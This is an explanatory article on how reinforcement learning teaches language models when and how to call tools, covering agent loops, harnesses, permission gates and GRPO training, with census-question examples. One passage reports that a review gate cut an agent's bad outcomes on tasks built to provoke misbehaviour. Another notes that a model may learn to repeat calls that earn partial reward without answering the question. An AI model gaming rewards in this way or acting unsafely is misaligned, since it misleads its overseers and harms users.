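# Training language models with reinforcement learning to decide when and how to call tools

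## Background: tool calls, agent loops and reinforcement learning

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and produces more text, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. On its own it cannot look up today's news, run a program or send an email. The usual remedy is tool use, in which developers connect the model to software that can do these things, and the model learns to write requests that the software can read and carry out.

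An agent needs some way to determine when to request a tool call, which tool to use, what inputs to supply and when to stop. Developers used to write much of this into the surrounding software as fixed rules. Since about 2024, AI companies have increasingly trained it into the model with reinforcement learning. In this method, the model attempts a task many times, a scoring procedure grades the attempts, and training makes the behaviour that led to good scores more likely. The tools and the permissions that govern them stay outside the model.

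### One tool call from start to finish

Take a model with two tools, a search engine and a calculator. A user asks how much a city's population grew between two censuses.

Before the question arrives, the developer describes each tool in a tool schema, which gives the tool's name, purpose and input fields. The search tool's schema might contain the name `search`, a one-line description and a single field, `query`. The model receives the schema as text, but it never receives the code that runs the tool. According to OpenAI's developer guide *Function calling*, the company's servers insert the schemas into the system message (the instructions at the top of the model's input) in a syntax the model was trained on, and developers pay for those tokens as input.

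The model now produces its reply. If the reply is a tool call, it is a piece of structured text along these lines:

`{"name": "search", "arguments": {"query": "city population last two censuses"}}`

The request has no effect until other software acts on it. Anthropic's *How tool use works*, the equivalent guide for the Claude models, states that "The model never runs anything on its own." Ordinary software reads the request, sends the query to a search engine and copies the results into the model's context, meaning all the text on which the model bases its next token. It then starts the model again. The context now holds two population figures (412,000 and 463,500 in this invented example). The model writes a second request, this time for the calculator to subtract the smaller figure from the larger. The software copies the result, 51,500, into the context in the same way, and the model answers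 in plain prose that the city grew by 51,500 people, or 12.5%.

OpenAI has published the raw text format behind such an exchange for gpt-oss, a family of models that anyone can download. The model writes a header with the function's name, then the inputs, then a special marker for a tool call. The surrounding software stops generating at the marker, runs the function, adds the output to the transcript under the tool's name and feeds the whole transcript back to the model, including its earlier reasoning. If the software kept generating past the marker, the model might well write a plausible search result of its own, so a population figure in the transcript is a real search result only if the software put it there.

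A client tool runs in the application developer's code, and a server tool runs on the model provider's machines. Web search in Claude is a server tool, so several searches can take place before the developer's application receives anything. In both cases, the model writes a request and gets text back.

### The agent loop and its decisions

The census answer took two calls, but a programming task can take hundreds. The agent loop is the cycle that links these calls. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how it works in Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. The software assembles a prompt from instructions, tool schemas and the user's message, and queries the model. If the output contains a tool call, the software runs it, appends the result to the prompt and queries the model again. The loop ends when the model produces a message without a tool call, which may be an answer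 or a question back to the user. For client tools, Anthropic describes this as a `while` loop that runs the requested tool and continues as long as the model's reply ends in a tool request.

That loop contains nothing about cities or censuses. It would run unchanged for a tax return.

The loop is one part of the harness, the software around the model that builds its input, offers tools, runs calls, keeps state and applies permissions. McAteer (2026), in *The Evolution of the Agent Harness*, defines the harness more broadly, as everything that makes the agent work apart from the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Every call and result adds text to the context, and a model can take in only a limited amount at once. Bolin explains that when a Codex conversation passes a set length, the harness replaces the history with a shorter version. The model can then use information from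 its earlier searches only if the shorter version preserves it.

Even the census question involves a fair number of decisions:

- **Search or rely on memory.** The figures may have been in the training data. Anthropic's *Tool use with Claude* describes the default behaviour of its models as answering directly from stable knowledge, and calling a tool when the request fits the tool's description and the answer is not already in the context. An old census is stable knowledge. A recent one may postdate the training data altogether.
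- **Ask or assume.** The user may not have specified which censuses, or whether the suburbs count. Anthropic gives the parallel case of a weather tool that needs a location when the user has named none. Its Opus models are much more likely to ask for the missing detail, while its Sonnet models may fill in a guess such as New York.
- **Which query.** One search could cover both censuses, or each could have its own.
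- **Whether to check.** One search extract may give the population of the city proper and the other that of the metropolitan area. The subtraction would then be flawless and the answer wrong.
- **When to stop.** A fourth search that confirms the third adds delay and expense and leaves the answer as it was.

### Policy, trajectory and reward

Reinforcement learning has a standard vocabulary for all this. Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *ReAct*, write the context at step $t$ as

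$$c_t = (o_1, a_1, \ldots, o_{t-1}, a_{t-1}, o_t)$$

where each $o$ is an observation, such as the user's question or a page of search results, and each $a$ is an action. A policy, $\pi(a_t \mid c_t)$, gives the probability of each possible next action in that context. When a language model makes the decisions, the model is the policy. Its weights determine how likely it is, given the census question, to produce a search request, a calculator request, a clarifying question or an answer. The phrase "decision policy" refers to this mapping from what has happened so far to what comes next.

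A trajectory is one complete attempt at a task, including the model's text, its tool calls and their results. The same model will usually produce different trajectories for the same question, because sampling picks each token partly at random, according to the model's probabilities. Reinforcement learning depends on this variation because it compares different trajectories.

A reward is a number that scores a trajectory. The simplest version gives 1 if the final answer matches a known correct one and 0 if it does not. Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Evolution of Tool Use in LLM Agents*, a survey of the field, state the goal of training more generally, as maximising the expected value of

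$$R_{\text{task}}(q, \tau, y) - \lambda \cdot \text{Cost}(\tau)$$

Here $q$ is the question, $\tau$ is the trajectory and $y$ is the final answer. The cost can measure the number of calls, delay, fees or risk, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. If $\lambda$ is zero, a model that searches forty times for the city's population can score as well as one that searches once.

### Copying demonstrations and learning by trial

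One of the two main ways to train such a policy is supervised fine-tuning. People (or another model) produce demonstrations, and training adjusts the weights so that the model assigns a higher probability to each token the demonstrator wrote. A demonstration for the census question would be a full transcript with a sensible query, the calculator call and the final answer. This works well for teaching the model what form its output should take. *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021), an early project that taught a model to browse the web, needed demonstrations because a model trained only on ordinary text has not learned which browser commands are valid.

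The same researchers also pointed out that training on demonstrations does not directly optimise answer quality and is unlikely to make a model much better than the people it copies.

Imitation can also fail on long tasks because the training examples rarely show how to recover from mistakes. Understanding AI's *Reinforcement learning, explained with a minimum of math and jargon* (2025) describes an experiment by Stephane Ross, then a graduate student at Carnegie Mellon University, who trained a neural network to imitate his play in a kart-racing video game. Ross drove well and stayed near the middle of the track, so the network had few examples of what to do near the edge. Once it drifted a little, it tended to drift further and fall off. Similarly, records of a person searching competently contain few examples of how to proceed after a useless page of results.

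McAteer calculates that an agent that gets each step right 95% of the time will complete a 20-step task only about 36% of the time ($0.95^{20} \approx 0.36$), if the steps are independent and every error makes the task fail. Ross's result suggests that the actual success rate can be lower, since one error makes the next more likely. It can also be much higher if the model notices and repairs its errors.

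Reinforcement learning lets the model learn from its own attempts, including its errors. Suppose it attempts the census question eight times. In five attempts it finds both figures and subtracts correctly, in two it recalls a wrong figure from memory, and in one it confuses the city with the metropolitan area. A scoring program compares each answer with the correct one. Training then makes the actions in the five correct attempts more likely and those in the other three less likely, without anyone showing the model which query to write. If one of the five began with a useless search and recovered, training makes the recovery more likely too.

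Reinforcement learning requires a reliable way to score the answers. A score for the final answer alone doesn't reflect how the model got there, so a lucky guess from memory scores as high as a careful search. The method also needs some successes to build on. If none of the eight attempts contains a valid tool call, there is no good tool use to reinforce. Partly for that reason, developers often combine the two methods. They use demonstrations to teach the syntax and typical patterns of tool use, and reinforcement learning to improve the model's decisions.

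### History: who made the tool decisions, 2021 to 2023

WebGPT used both human demonstrations and reinforcement learning, and reinforcement learning contributed less. Nakano and colleagues at OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 6,000 demonstrations of people browsing, after which the model chose each command itself. They also trained a reward model, a second network that predicts which of two answers people will prefer. After reinforcement learning against that reward model, people preferred the model's answers to those of the demonstration-trained model 58% of the time. Sampling 64 answers from the demonstration-trained model and keeping the one with the highest predicted score raised that figure to 68%. Combining reinforcement learning with this sampling added little, so the models in the main evaluation left it out and had learned their browsing decisions by copying people.

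ReAct's main experiments involved no training. Yao and colleagues put a few worked examples into the prompt of Google's PaLM model. Guided by these examples, the model alternated written reasoning with actions it chose, such as searching Wikipedia. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) later attributed ReAct's success in sequential tasks, such as a text-based household game, to the close resemblance between the examples and the test problems.

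In *Toolformer*, Schick, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues (2023) trained a language model to decide when and how to call tools without using reinforcement learning. Their model inserted trial calls into ordinary text, and they fine-tuned it on the calls whose results made the following words easier to predict. The trained model chose which tool to call and when, though a rule made calls more frequent by starting one whenever the call marker was among the ten most likely next tokens. The model was limited to one call per input, so it could not run a search and then a calculation.

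Significant Gravitas' *Auto-GPT*, an open-source program from the spring of 2023, prompted GPT-4 in a loop to pursue whatever goal the user set. GPT-4 chose the commands, and by default a person approved them. Understanding AI reports that most users had given up on it by the end of that year because GPT-4 tended to make a small early mistake and then get off track. Agents that could finish long tasks began to appear in the second half of 2024, as AI companies shifted more of their training budgets towards methods that included reinforcement learning. The timing suggests that this shift contributed but does not prove it, and McAteer attributes the agents' later progress to both better models and better harnesses.

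## Who decides and who executes: two separate questions

A programmer could answer the census question with a script that always sends two searches, subtracts the smaller figure from the larger, and uses the model only to put the result into a sentence. Or the programmer could give the model the question and the two tool schemas and let it pick every step. Both agents would report growth of 51,500 people, so a user could not tell whether code or the model had chosen the searches.

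Whose computer ran the searches is a separate question from who decided to run them. Either agent could use a client tool or a server tool for search. People tend to merge the two questions, probably because letting the model choose and letting the provider run the tools both leave a developer with less code to maintain.

### Two definitions of an agent

The best-known labels for the first question come from Sang, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Pipelines*, a survey of how developers build agents. They define a pipeline-based agent by the formula

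$$a = f_{\text{pipeline}}(\pi_\theta)$$

Here $a$ is the action the agent finally takes, $\pi_\theta$ is the policy of the language model with weights $\theta$, and $f_{\text{pipeline}}$ is the logic that people have written around the model. This function takes the whole policy as input rather than a single reply, so the code can query the model several times with different prompts, discard some replies and combine the rest by fixed rules. One of the survey's examples is HuggingGPT, which uses ChatGPT as a coordinator but always follows the same sequence of planning the task, selecting specialist models, running them and writing a response.

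For a model-native agent, the formula is

$$\pi_{\text{agent}} \equiv \pi_\theta$$

where $\pi_{\text{agent}}$ is the policy of the complete agent and the sign $\equiv$ means that the two are identical. In every state $s$, the agent takes action $a$ with exactly the probability $\pi_\theta(a \mid s)$ that the model gives it.

The census script is pipeline-based under this definition. Sang and colleagues grant that such scripts are predictable and easy to debug, but object that a script can handle only the situations its programmer foresaw. If one search returns the population of the metropolitan area, for example, the script subtracts it anyway.

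### Four steps between a task and an action

The identity $\pi_{\text{agent}} \equiv \pi_\theta$ is too strong for an agent in actual use, because the model's output is only one of the things that determine what happens. With $c_t$ again standing for the history of the task up to step $t$, and $T$ for the tool schemas and instructions, each turn of the loop has four steps:

1. The harness builds the model's input: $x_t = H(c_t, T)$.
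2. The model samples an action: $a_t \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x_t)$. **Training changes this step, and only this one, by changing $\theta$.**
3. If the action is a tool call, a permission gate allows or refuses it. $G(a_t)$ is 1 for a call that the gate allows and 0 for one that it refuses. If the gate refers the call to a person, $G(a_t)$ is the chance that the person approves.
4. The execution layer runs an allowed call and returns the result: $o_{t+1} = E(a_t)$. After a refusal, the model receives a notice of the refusal instead.

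The probability that a particular tool call $a$ actually runs is therefore

$$P(a \text{ runs} \mid c_t) = \pi_\theta(a \mid H(c_t, T)) \cdot G(a)$$

Suppose that at the start of the census task the model assigns a probability of 0.70 to a search, 0.10 to a calculator call, 0.15 to a clarifying question and 0.05 to an immediate answer. A company that forbids outside searches sets $G$ to 0 for all of them. The probability that a search runs falls to zero, but the model's weights do not change. For the identity to hold, the gate would have to allow every call the model might write, and the harness would have to pass on the whole history unaltered.

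How the harness builds the input can greatly affect a model's performance. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark that requires a model to work out the rules of unfamiliar puzzle games. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the model scored 62.7% with a standard harness, which lets it carry forward notes that it chooses to keep. With a harness that preserved its reasoning between requests and compacted long conversations, it scored 99.9%, and the cost of the run fell from $26,000 to $19,000. OpenAI had seen the same effect with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, as it reported in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). In a game where no leading model on the public leaderboard had got past the first level, Sol completed all six once the harness retained its reasoning and compacted the conversation. Neither setting contains a rule about how to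 play. They mostly stop the harness from discarding reasoning that the model has already done, so the model still deserves most of the credit for solving the puzzles. But a benchmark score measures the model and the harness together. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports the 99.9% in the main text and mentions the harness in a footnote.

The gate can matter as much as the model. Codex has one called Auto-review, which can deny an action the model proposes. OpenAI tested it on computer-use tasks chosen to provoke misbehaviour. GPT-5.6 Sol's rate of bad outcomes was 22.0% without Auto-review and 4.3% with it, while GPT-6 Astra's was 2.4% without it and 1.8% with it. Adding Auto-review to Sol or replacing Sol with Astra would each have removed most of the bad outcomes in this test, so someone who saw only the 4.3% and the 2.4% could not have told which change produced which figure.

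Sang and colleagues expect the surrounding software to remain, but its role to shift from making up for what models cannot do towards services such as authenticating agents and recording their actions. The identity they state is better read as a claim about the sampling step, where trained weights rather than handwritten rules choose the action. Below, a "learned" decision is one made in this way.

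### Choosing a call and running it

Anthropic divides the tools available to Claude into three classes according to where their code runs and who wrote the schema:

- User-defined tools, such as a lookup in a company's order database. The developer writes the schema and runs the code. These account for the vast majority of tool use.
- Anthropic-schema tools, which cover saved notes, shell commands, file editing, and control of a desktop or browser. Anthropic writes the schema, and the developer's application runs the code.
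- Server tools, which cover web search, fetching web pages, running code in Anthropic's own environment, and searching for other tools. Anthropic runs these itself.

The two questions are easiest to confuse with Anthropic-schema tools. Anthropic designed the shell tool and has trained Claude on its exact schema, but the command runs on the developer's machine, so the shell tool is a client tool in the same sense as the order lookup.

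Crossing the two questions gives four combinations, and real products occupy all of them:

| | The tool runs on the client | The tool runs on the provider's servers |
|---|---|---|
| **The model chooses the call** | Claude using a developer's weather tool or Anthropic's shell tool | Web search in Claude; OpenAI's Deep Research |
| **Code chooses the call** | A location lookup that always triggers a second function | Google's early Deep Research |

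The right-hand column contains two products named "Deep Research." Google offered the first, an agent that searches the web repeatedly and writes a report. According to Sang and colleagues, its early versions relied on an engineered pipeline to manage the searches and the writing. OpenAI's product used a version of its o3 model fine-tuned for the job, and the model planned the research. Both companies ran the searches for their users, so readers can't tell from where the tools run whether a pipeline or the model directs the research.

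The arrangement in the lower left cell is fairly ordinary. OpenAI advises developers to take decisions away from the model when the answer is always the same. If an application always marks a location after looking it up, the developer should put the marking inside the lookup function, so that the model makes one call and code makes the other. Similarly, if the application already knows a customer's order number, code should supply it to the refund tool instead of leaving the model to fill it in. A well-built agent from 2026 will therefore usually script some decisions, because their answers are known in advance.

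Moving a tool to the server changes who operates the loop. If a developer replaces a client-side search tool with Claude's server-side web search, the model still chooses the queries. But the application, which used to receive each request before it ran and could refuse it, now usually receives the request and the result together after the search has run.

Where a tool runs is set separately for each tool, and one reply can call both server and client tools. If Claude requests both in the same group of parallel calls, Anthropic's servers first return control to the application, then run the server tool once the application has sent back the client tool's result. In *Your Agent Is Not the Model*, Wright (2026) usefully divides an agent system into a harness, a model and an inference service, which hosts the model, runs it and bills for it. Server tools complicate this division. Wright describes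 the service as taking text in and giving text out, but a service that also runs searches and repeats the loop is doing part of the harness's work.

### Cases that are hard to classify

Using a tool involves several decisions: whether to call one, which one to call, what inputs to give it, and when to stop. The same agent can follow a script for one of these decisions and learn another, and most of the awkward cases become manageable when each decision is considered separately.

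ReAct is hard to classify for a different reason. It put worked examples into the prompt of a model with no training in tool use, and the model picked every action. Sang and colleagues still count ReAct as pipeline-based, because their $f_{\text{pipeline}}$ covers prompts as well as code. They reason that examples in a prompt only elicit a behaviour, by making text that resembles them more probable. The examples don't change the weights, so the behaviour may disappear when they are removed.

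That differs from training, but if any prompt counts as a pipeline, the definition covers nearly everything. Anthropic's *Define tools* shows that the company's servers build a system prompt containing formatting instructions and the tool definitions for every request that includes tools. Anthropic also calls detailed tool descriptions by far the most important factor in how well Claude uses tools, and advises developers to explain in them when a tool should and shouldn't be used. So even an extensively trained model still gets some of its guidance on when to call tools from text that people write.

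A more useful test is to remove the demonstrations and see what happens. ReAct's model needed them. OpenAI now warns that adding examples may hurt the performance of its reasoning models, which write out intermediate reasoning before they answer. It therefore seems best to say that ReAct's model decided, and that it had learned how from the prompt rather than from training in tool use.

With forced tool choice, the developer's code requires a tool call and the model fills in the rest. Developers who use Claude can set a `tool_choice` field to one of four values. `auto`, the default, lets the model decide whether to call a tool, `any` requires it to call some tool, `tool` requires it to call the one the developer names, and `none` prevents it from calling any. OpenAI offers close equivalents. Anthropic enforces a call by prefilling the reply, so its servers write the opening of a tool call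 and the model continues from there.

With the invented probabilities from earlier, `any` rules out the clarifying question and the immediate answer. The remaining 0.80 is then shared between the two tools in the same proportion as before:

$$P(\text{search} \mid \text{some tool}) = \frac{0.70}{0.70 + 0.10} = 0.875$$

Naming the search tool raises this probability to 1. The model writes the query in both cases, so the choice of inputs is still learned. The calculation is approximate because a forced call also skips the reasoning the model would otherwise have written first, which might have changed its choice.

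Anthropic has withdrawn this control from its newest models. According to Anthropic's *Migrating to Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1*, Claude Fable 5 accepted all four values, while Fable 5.1 returns an error for `any` and `tool`. So do Fable 5.2, Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5. The recommended replacement is to leave the setting on `auto` and add a sentence to the prompt, such as an instruction to call the summary tool with the result. A separate "strict" setting still guarantees that the inputs match the schema if the model makes the call. A developer's code can still forbid tool calls, but otherwise the model now decides whether to make one, and it will presumably follow a plain instruction nearly every time.

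Some applications use a router, software that selects a subset of the tools before the model sees the question. In the four-step notation, the router changes $T$. The fewer tools it passes on, the less is left for the model to decide. Passing on only the calculator rules out a search, while passing on fifteen tools out of two hundred leaves most of the choice open. OpenAI suggests offering fewer than 20 functions at the start of a turn, so large applications need some selection of this kind. The router may itself be a trained model, in which case the selection is also learned, but in different weights. With the tool-search feature that both companies offer, the main model can make the selection itself by searching a catalogue, and the definitions it finds are added to its context.

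When a search loop runs wholly on the provider's servers, the application sends one request and receives one finished answer, much as it would from a fixed pipeline. But Claude still reads each set of results and decides whether to search again, and those decisions are as learned as they would be with a client tool. OpenAI's *Using tools* describes the same default for OpenAI's models, which typically search the web when a question needs information from after their training. The model can choose to stop early, but Anthropic's code also sets an iteration limit on the loop. A model that reaches the limit pauses mid-task until the application sends the conversation back.

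The last case involves two models. In AI-SearchPlanner, one of several such systems in the survey by Sang and colleagues, a small trained model decides what to look up and in what order, and a large model with frozen weights answers the question. Sang and colleagues class this as model-native because training shaped the planning. The identity doesn't hold literally, because the agent's behaviour depends on two sets of weights and training changed only one. The classification is still reasonable for the search decisions, which all come from the trained model.

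Sang and colleagues count writing a call in the correct syntax as part of "execution," so some of their frozen "executors" are language models that turn a plan into a tool call. In the four steps above, this is still sampling, but a second model does it. The software that runs the finished call is outside both models.

### What companies have disclosed about the training

These distinctions don't explain how a given commercial model came to make its decisions, and outsiders depend on the developer for that information. The clearest statement, already old, dates from 16 April 2025, when OpenAI (2025) announced the reasoning models o3 and o4-mini. It wrote that it had used reinforcement learning to teach both models to think through when a tool is worth calling, as well as how to call it. The tools included web search, a Python interpreter and image generation. In the system card (a safety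 report published with a model) released the same day, OpenAI (2025) added that the models use tools while reasoning, for example to crop an image or run a calculation before continuing.

The announcement of o3 and o4-mini was an early public case of a company saying that reinforcement learning had taught a widely used model when to call tools. Sang and colleagues treat o3 as the example of tool use moving inside the model. The announcement didn't describe the tasks, the reward or the algorithm, and its benchmark results do little to test whether the models learned when to call tools. With a Python interpreter, o4-mini solved 99.5% of the problems in a 2025 mathematics competition on its first attempt. That suggests it used Python well, but a model that ran Python on every problem, even when it didn't need to, could have scored the same. Neither model is still available in ChatGPT.

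Newer documents tend to be vaguer on this point. OpenAI writes in the training section of its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that its models learn to reason through reinforcement learning, but does not mention tools there. The launch announcement adds only that Astra received "targeted training for professional environments". Anthropic states that it has optimised Claude on thousands of successful trajectories that use its own tool schemas, but does not specify whether these were demonstrations to copy or high-scoring attempts in reinforcement learning. *Behold Mythos!*, a DeepLearning.AI article on Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, lists their training data and methods as undisclosed.

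These companies very likely still use reinforcement learning to teach tool use, given what OpenAI said in 2025 and how much agents have improved since. But the evidence about which rewards produce which behaviors comes mainly from models whose developers have published their methods.

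## How reinforcement learning trains tool use

Most published methods repeat the same basic training step. The training software picks a batch of tasks, has the current model attempt each task several times with working tools, scores the attempts, and updates the model's weights. It then starts again with new tasks and the updated model.

*Search-R1* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) used a particularly simple method to train Qwen2.5 models with 3 billion and 7 billion weights to answer factual questions with a search engine. The prompt tells the model that it can search any number of times by writing a query between two tags. When the closing tag appears, software pauses the model, runs the query on a 2018 copy of Wikipedia and inserts the top three passages into the transcript. The model then continues until it writes a final answer or reaches a limit on the number of actions. The reward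 is 1 if the answer exactly matches the reference answer and 0 if it doesn't. The model received no reward for searching or for writing good queries, and no demonstrations of either.

### From scores to advantages

Training uses the advantage, which measures how much higher or lower a trajectory's reward is than the rewards in a comparison set. The comparison is needed because a correct answer is worth learning from when the model nearly always fails the question, but is no reason to change anything when the model always gets it right.

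Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which Shao, Wang and colleagues introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), uses the model's other attempts at the same task as the comparison set. If the model makes $N$ attempts with rewards $R_1, \ldots, R_N$, the advantage of attempt $i$ is

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R_1, \ldots, R_N)}{\text{std}(R_1, \ldots, R_N)}$$

Suppose the model attempts the census question four times:

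| Attempt | What the model does | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Finds both figures with two searches, subtracts with the calculator, looks up the city's area for no reason, answers 51,500 | 1 | +1.73 |
| 2 | Answers from memory and gets it wrong | 0 | −0.58 |
| 3 | Confuses the city with the metropolitan area | 0 | −0.58 |
| 4 | Finds both figures with the same two searches, subtracts without the calculator and makes a slip | 0 | −0.58 |

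The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{(0.75^2 + 3 \times 0.25^2)/4} = 0.433$. The successful attempt therefore gets $0.75/0.433 = +1.73$, and each failure gets $-0.25/0.433 = -0.58$.

With rewards of 0 and 1, the advantages depend only on the fraction $p$ of attempts that succeed. A success gets $\sqrt{(1-p)/p}$ and a failure gets $-\sqrt{p/(1-p)}$, so the rarer outcome gets the larger advantage in absolute value. If seven attempts out of eight succeed, each success gets +0.38 and the failure gets −2.65.

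If every attempt in a group scores the same, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group. This happens often. If a model has a 25% chance of answering correctly, four attempts will be all right or all wrong 32% of the time. Sixteen attempts reduce that to 1%, but on a task with a 1% chance of success, all sixteen will still score the same 85% of the time. Some training systems drop such groups, and *Sandman* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) traces this approach to a variant of GRPO called DAPO. Dropping the groups doesn't recover the computing time spent on them, so developers need plenty of tasks that the model solves only some of the time.

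### The GRPO objective

The advantages enter an objective, which training tries to maximise by changing the weights $\theta$. In the form that Jin and colleagues use for tool-using models, with slightly different notation, it is

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{1}{\sum_k m_{i,k}}\sum_{k} m_{i,k}\,\min\Big(\rho_{i,k}A_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho_{i,k},\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,A_i\Big) - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})\right]$$

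where

$$\rho_{i,k} = \frac{\pi_\theta(z_{i,k} \mid q, z_{i,<k})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(z_{i,k} \mid q, z_{i,<k})}$$

Here $q$ is the question, $z_{i,k}$ is the $k$-th token of attempt $i$, and $z_{i,<k}$ is everything before that token in the transcript, including tool results. The other terms are:

- $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the model as it was when it made the attempts, and $\pi_\theta$ is the model as training changes it. The expectation $\mathbb{E}$ averages over tasks and over attempts by $\pi_{\text{old}}$.
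- $\rho_{i,k}$ is the ratio of a token's probability now to its probability at the time of the attempt. It starts at 1.
- $m_{i,k}$ is the loss mask, which is 1 for a token the model wrote and 0 for a token that came from a tool. Dividing by its sum gives every attempt the same total weight, so each token counts for less in a longer attempt.
- $\text{clip}$ replaces any ratio outside the range from $1-\epsilon$ to $1+\epsilon$ with the nearest end of that range. A common value for $\epsilon$ is 0.2.
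- $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far the model's predictions have moved from those of a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, usually the model before reinforcement learning. The constant $\beta$ sets the penalty for moving away.

At the first update, every ratio is 1, so clipping has no effect and each token the model wrote contributes $A_i \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(z_{i,k} \mid q, z_{i,<k})$ to the gradient, before averaging. The update therefore raises the probability of every token the model wrote in attempt 1 and lowers the probability of those it wrote in each of the other attempts about a third as strongly.

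Clipping matters once the model has changed. Suppose the model gave a probability of 0.20 to the token that opens the first search in attempt 1, and earlier updates on the same batch have raised this to 0.25. The ratio is then 1.25. The unclipped term is $1.25 \times 1.73 = 2.16$ and the clipped one is $1.20 \times 1.73 = 2.08$. The objective takes the smaller value, which stays at 2.08 even if the token becomes more likely, so this term stops raising the token's probability. This limits how much a single lucky attempt can change the model. But if the updates have made a token from a failed attempt more likely, with the same ratio of 1.25, the smaller value is the unclipped one ($-0.73$ against $-0.70$), and training can still lower that token's probability.

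The batches can be fairly small. Two 2026 projects described below used 64 trajectories per step. One made 16 attempts at each of 4 tasks, and the other made 8 attempts at each of 8 tasks.

### Why the update skips tool results

The transcript of attempt 1 contains several pages of search results, which the model did not write. The loss mask leaves them out of the update, but they stay in the context, so the model still conditions every later token on them.

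Without the mask, the update would treat search results as if the model had written them. After a successful attempt, it would train the model to produce search results itself, and after a failure such as attempt 4, to assign a lower probability to an accurate census page. Neither would help the model decide when to search. Retrieved pages are also often longer than the model's own text, so they could account for most of the update. *R-Search* (2025) describes the effect as gradient noise, and *R1-Searcher* (2025), a similar project, also masks retrieved documents.

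Jin and colleagues trained the 7-billion-weight base model with and without the mask. Averaged over seven sets of questions, the model gave an exactly correct answer 43.1% of the time with the mask and 34.3% without it, and it did better with the mask on all seven. A conventional system that searches once and then answers scored 30.4%. The model trained without the mask still beat that system, but its lead was about 70% smaller.

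The mask depends on whether the model generated the text, not on what the text contains. In R-Search, the model restates in its own words the evidence it has found, and that restatement is included in the update because the model generated it.

### Which step earned the reward

The pointless search for the city's area in attempt 1 receives an advantage of +1.73, the same as every other step in that attempt. The two useful searches appear in attempts 1 and 4, so they receive +1.73 once and −0.58 once, a net of about +1.15 if the attempts are of similar length. In this group, training therefore encourages the pointless search more than the searches that found the answer. Working out which steps helped or hurt the result is the problem of credit assignment.

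Averaging over many groups of attempts partly solves the problem of crediting individual tool calls. Useful searches appear mostly in successful attempts. Pointless ones appear about as often in failures as in successes, so the updates that encourage and discourage them roughly cancel. This keeps pointless searching from increasing but doesn't reduce it, which is why some designers also penalise calls. Credit also gets noisier as tasks get longer, since a trajectory with hundreds of calls still yields only one reward.

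A simple adjustment is to discount the reward for earlier steps. Yu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *OpenForgeRL*, define the reward of step $t$ in a trajectory of $T$ steps as

$$r_t = \gamma^{T-t}\, r_T$$

Researchers typically set the discount factor $\gamma$ to 1, which gives every step the full reward. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a step ten places before the end would receive 35% of the reward. Such discounting seems a poor fit for research tasks, where the decisive step is often an early search.

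Turn-level rewards score each step separately. A designer could award 0.2 for any search whose results contain a correct population figure, which would reward the good searches in attempt 4 but not the bad subtraction. But the designer then has to define a good intermediate step for every kind of task, and the model may learn to repeat searches that earn the 0.2 without answering the question.

Feng, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Group-in-Group Policy Optimization* (GiGPO), get step-level information out of the final reward alone. Their method looks for points where different attempts reached the same state and compares what followed. Attempts 1 and 4 both reach a point where they have the same two figures. From there, attempt 1 calls the calculator and succeeds, while attempt 4 subtracts unaided and fails. The calculator call gets a positive step-level advantage and the unaided subtraction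 a negative one. GiGPO adds a multiple of this to the ordinary advantage:

$$A = A_{\text{trajectory}} + \omega A_{\text{step}}$$

Feng and colleagues reported gains over GRPO of more than 12% in a text-based household game and more than 9% on a simulated shopping site. States repeat often in both environments but much less often on the open web. If only one attempt reaches a state, as with the search for the city's area, there is no other attempt to compare it with.

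Developers can avoid the need for matching states by training a second network, a tool-call reward model, to predict whether a call was useful in its context. But the reward model makes mistakes, and reinforcement learning tends to find the calls that it scores too highly. Jin and colleagues avoided neural reward models in Search-R1 partly because large-scale reinforcement learning is sensitive to the form of the reward.

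The problem gets even harder when one model delegates work to others. According to *Language Model Harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers* (2026), a method called Recursive Agent Optimization deals with this by giving partial rewards to the sub-agents' trajectories.

### Training only the planner

Training fewer of the decisions also simplifies credit assignment. In *Agent-as-Tool* (Zhang, 2025), a planner decides what to find out, and a separate agent performs the search and reports back. Training changes only the planner, and the loss mask covers the other agent's reports just as it covers search results. Zhang used only 180 questions to train the planner. AI-SearchPlanner divides the work similarly.

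The Chinese company Moonshot AI applied the idea on a larger scale in *Kimi K2.5* (2026). The model's "Agent Swarm" feature splits a task into parts and works on them in parallel. Moonshot trained the model that assigns the parts and froze the sub-agents that carry them out, so that it would not have to divide the reward among them. *RoboHarness-RL* (2026) similarly trains a model to call a robot's perception, planning and movement tools while keeping the tools fixed.

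The planner's reward still depends on the frozen sub-agents. If a sub-agent fails to carry out a sensible request, the planner receives zero reward and training discourages the request. The planner can also adapt to the weaknesses of a particular sub-agent, and these habits may be unhelpful when a developer replaces it.

### Demonstrations on small models in 2025

Search-R1 averaged 43.1%, compared with 27.6% for the same base model after reinforcement learning without a search engine. This rules out the possibility that the model had only become better at answering questions from memory. The number of valid searches per question rose during training, even though the model was not directly rewarded for searching.

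The 3-billion-weight models gained less over the conventional system, with the best averaging 33.6% against the conventional system's 27.0%. The smaller models probably made fewer good searches in their early attempts, which would have left training with less to reinforce.

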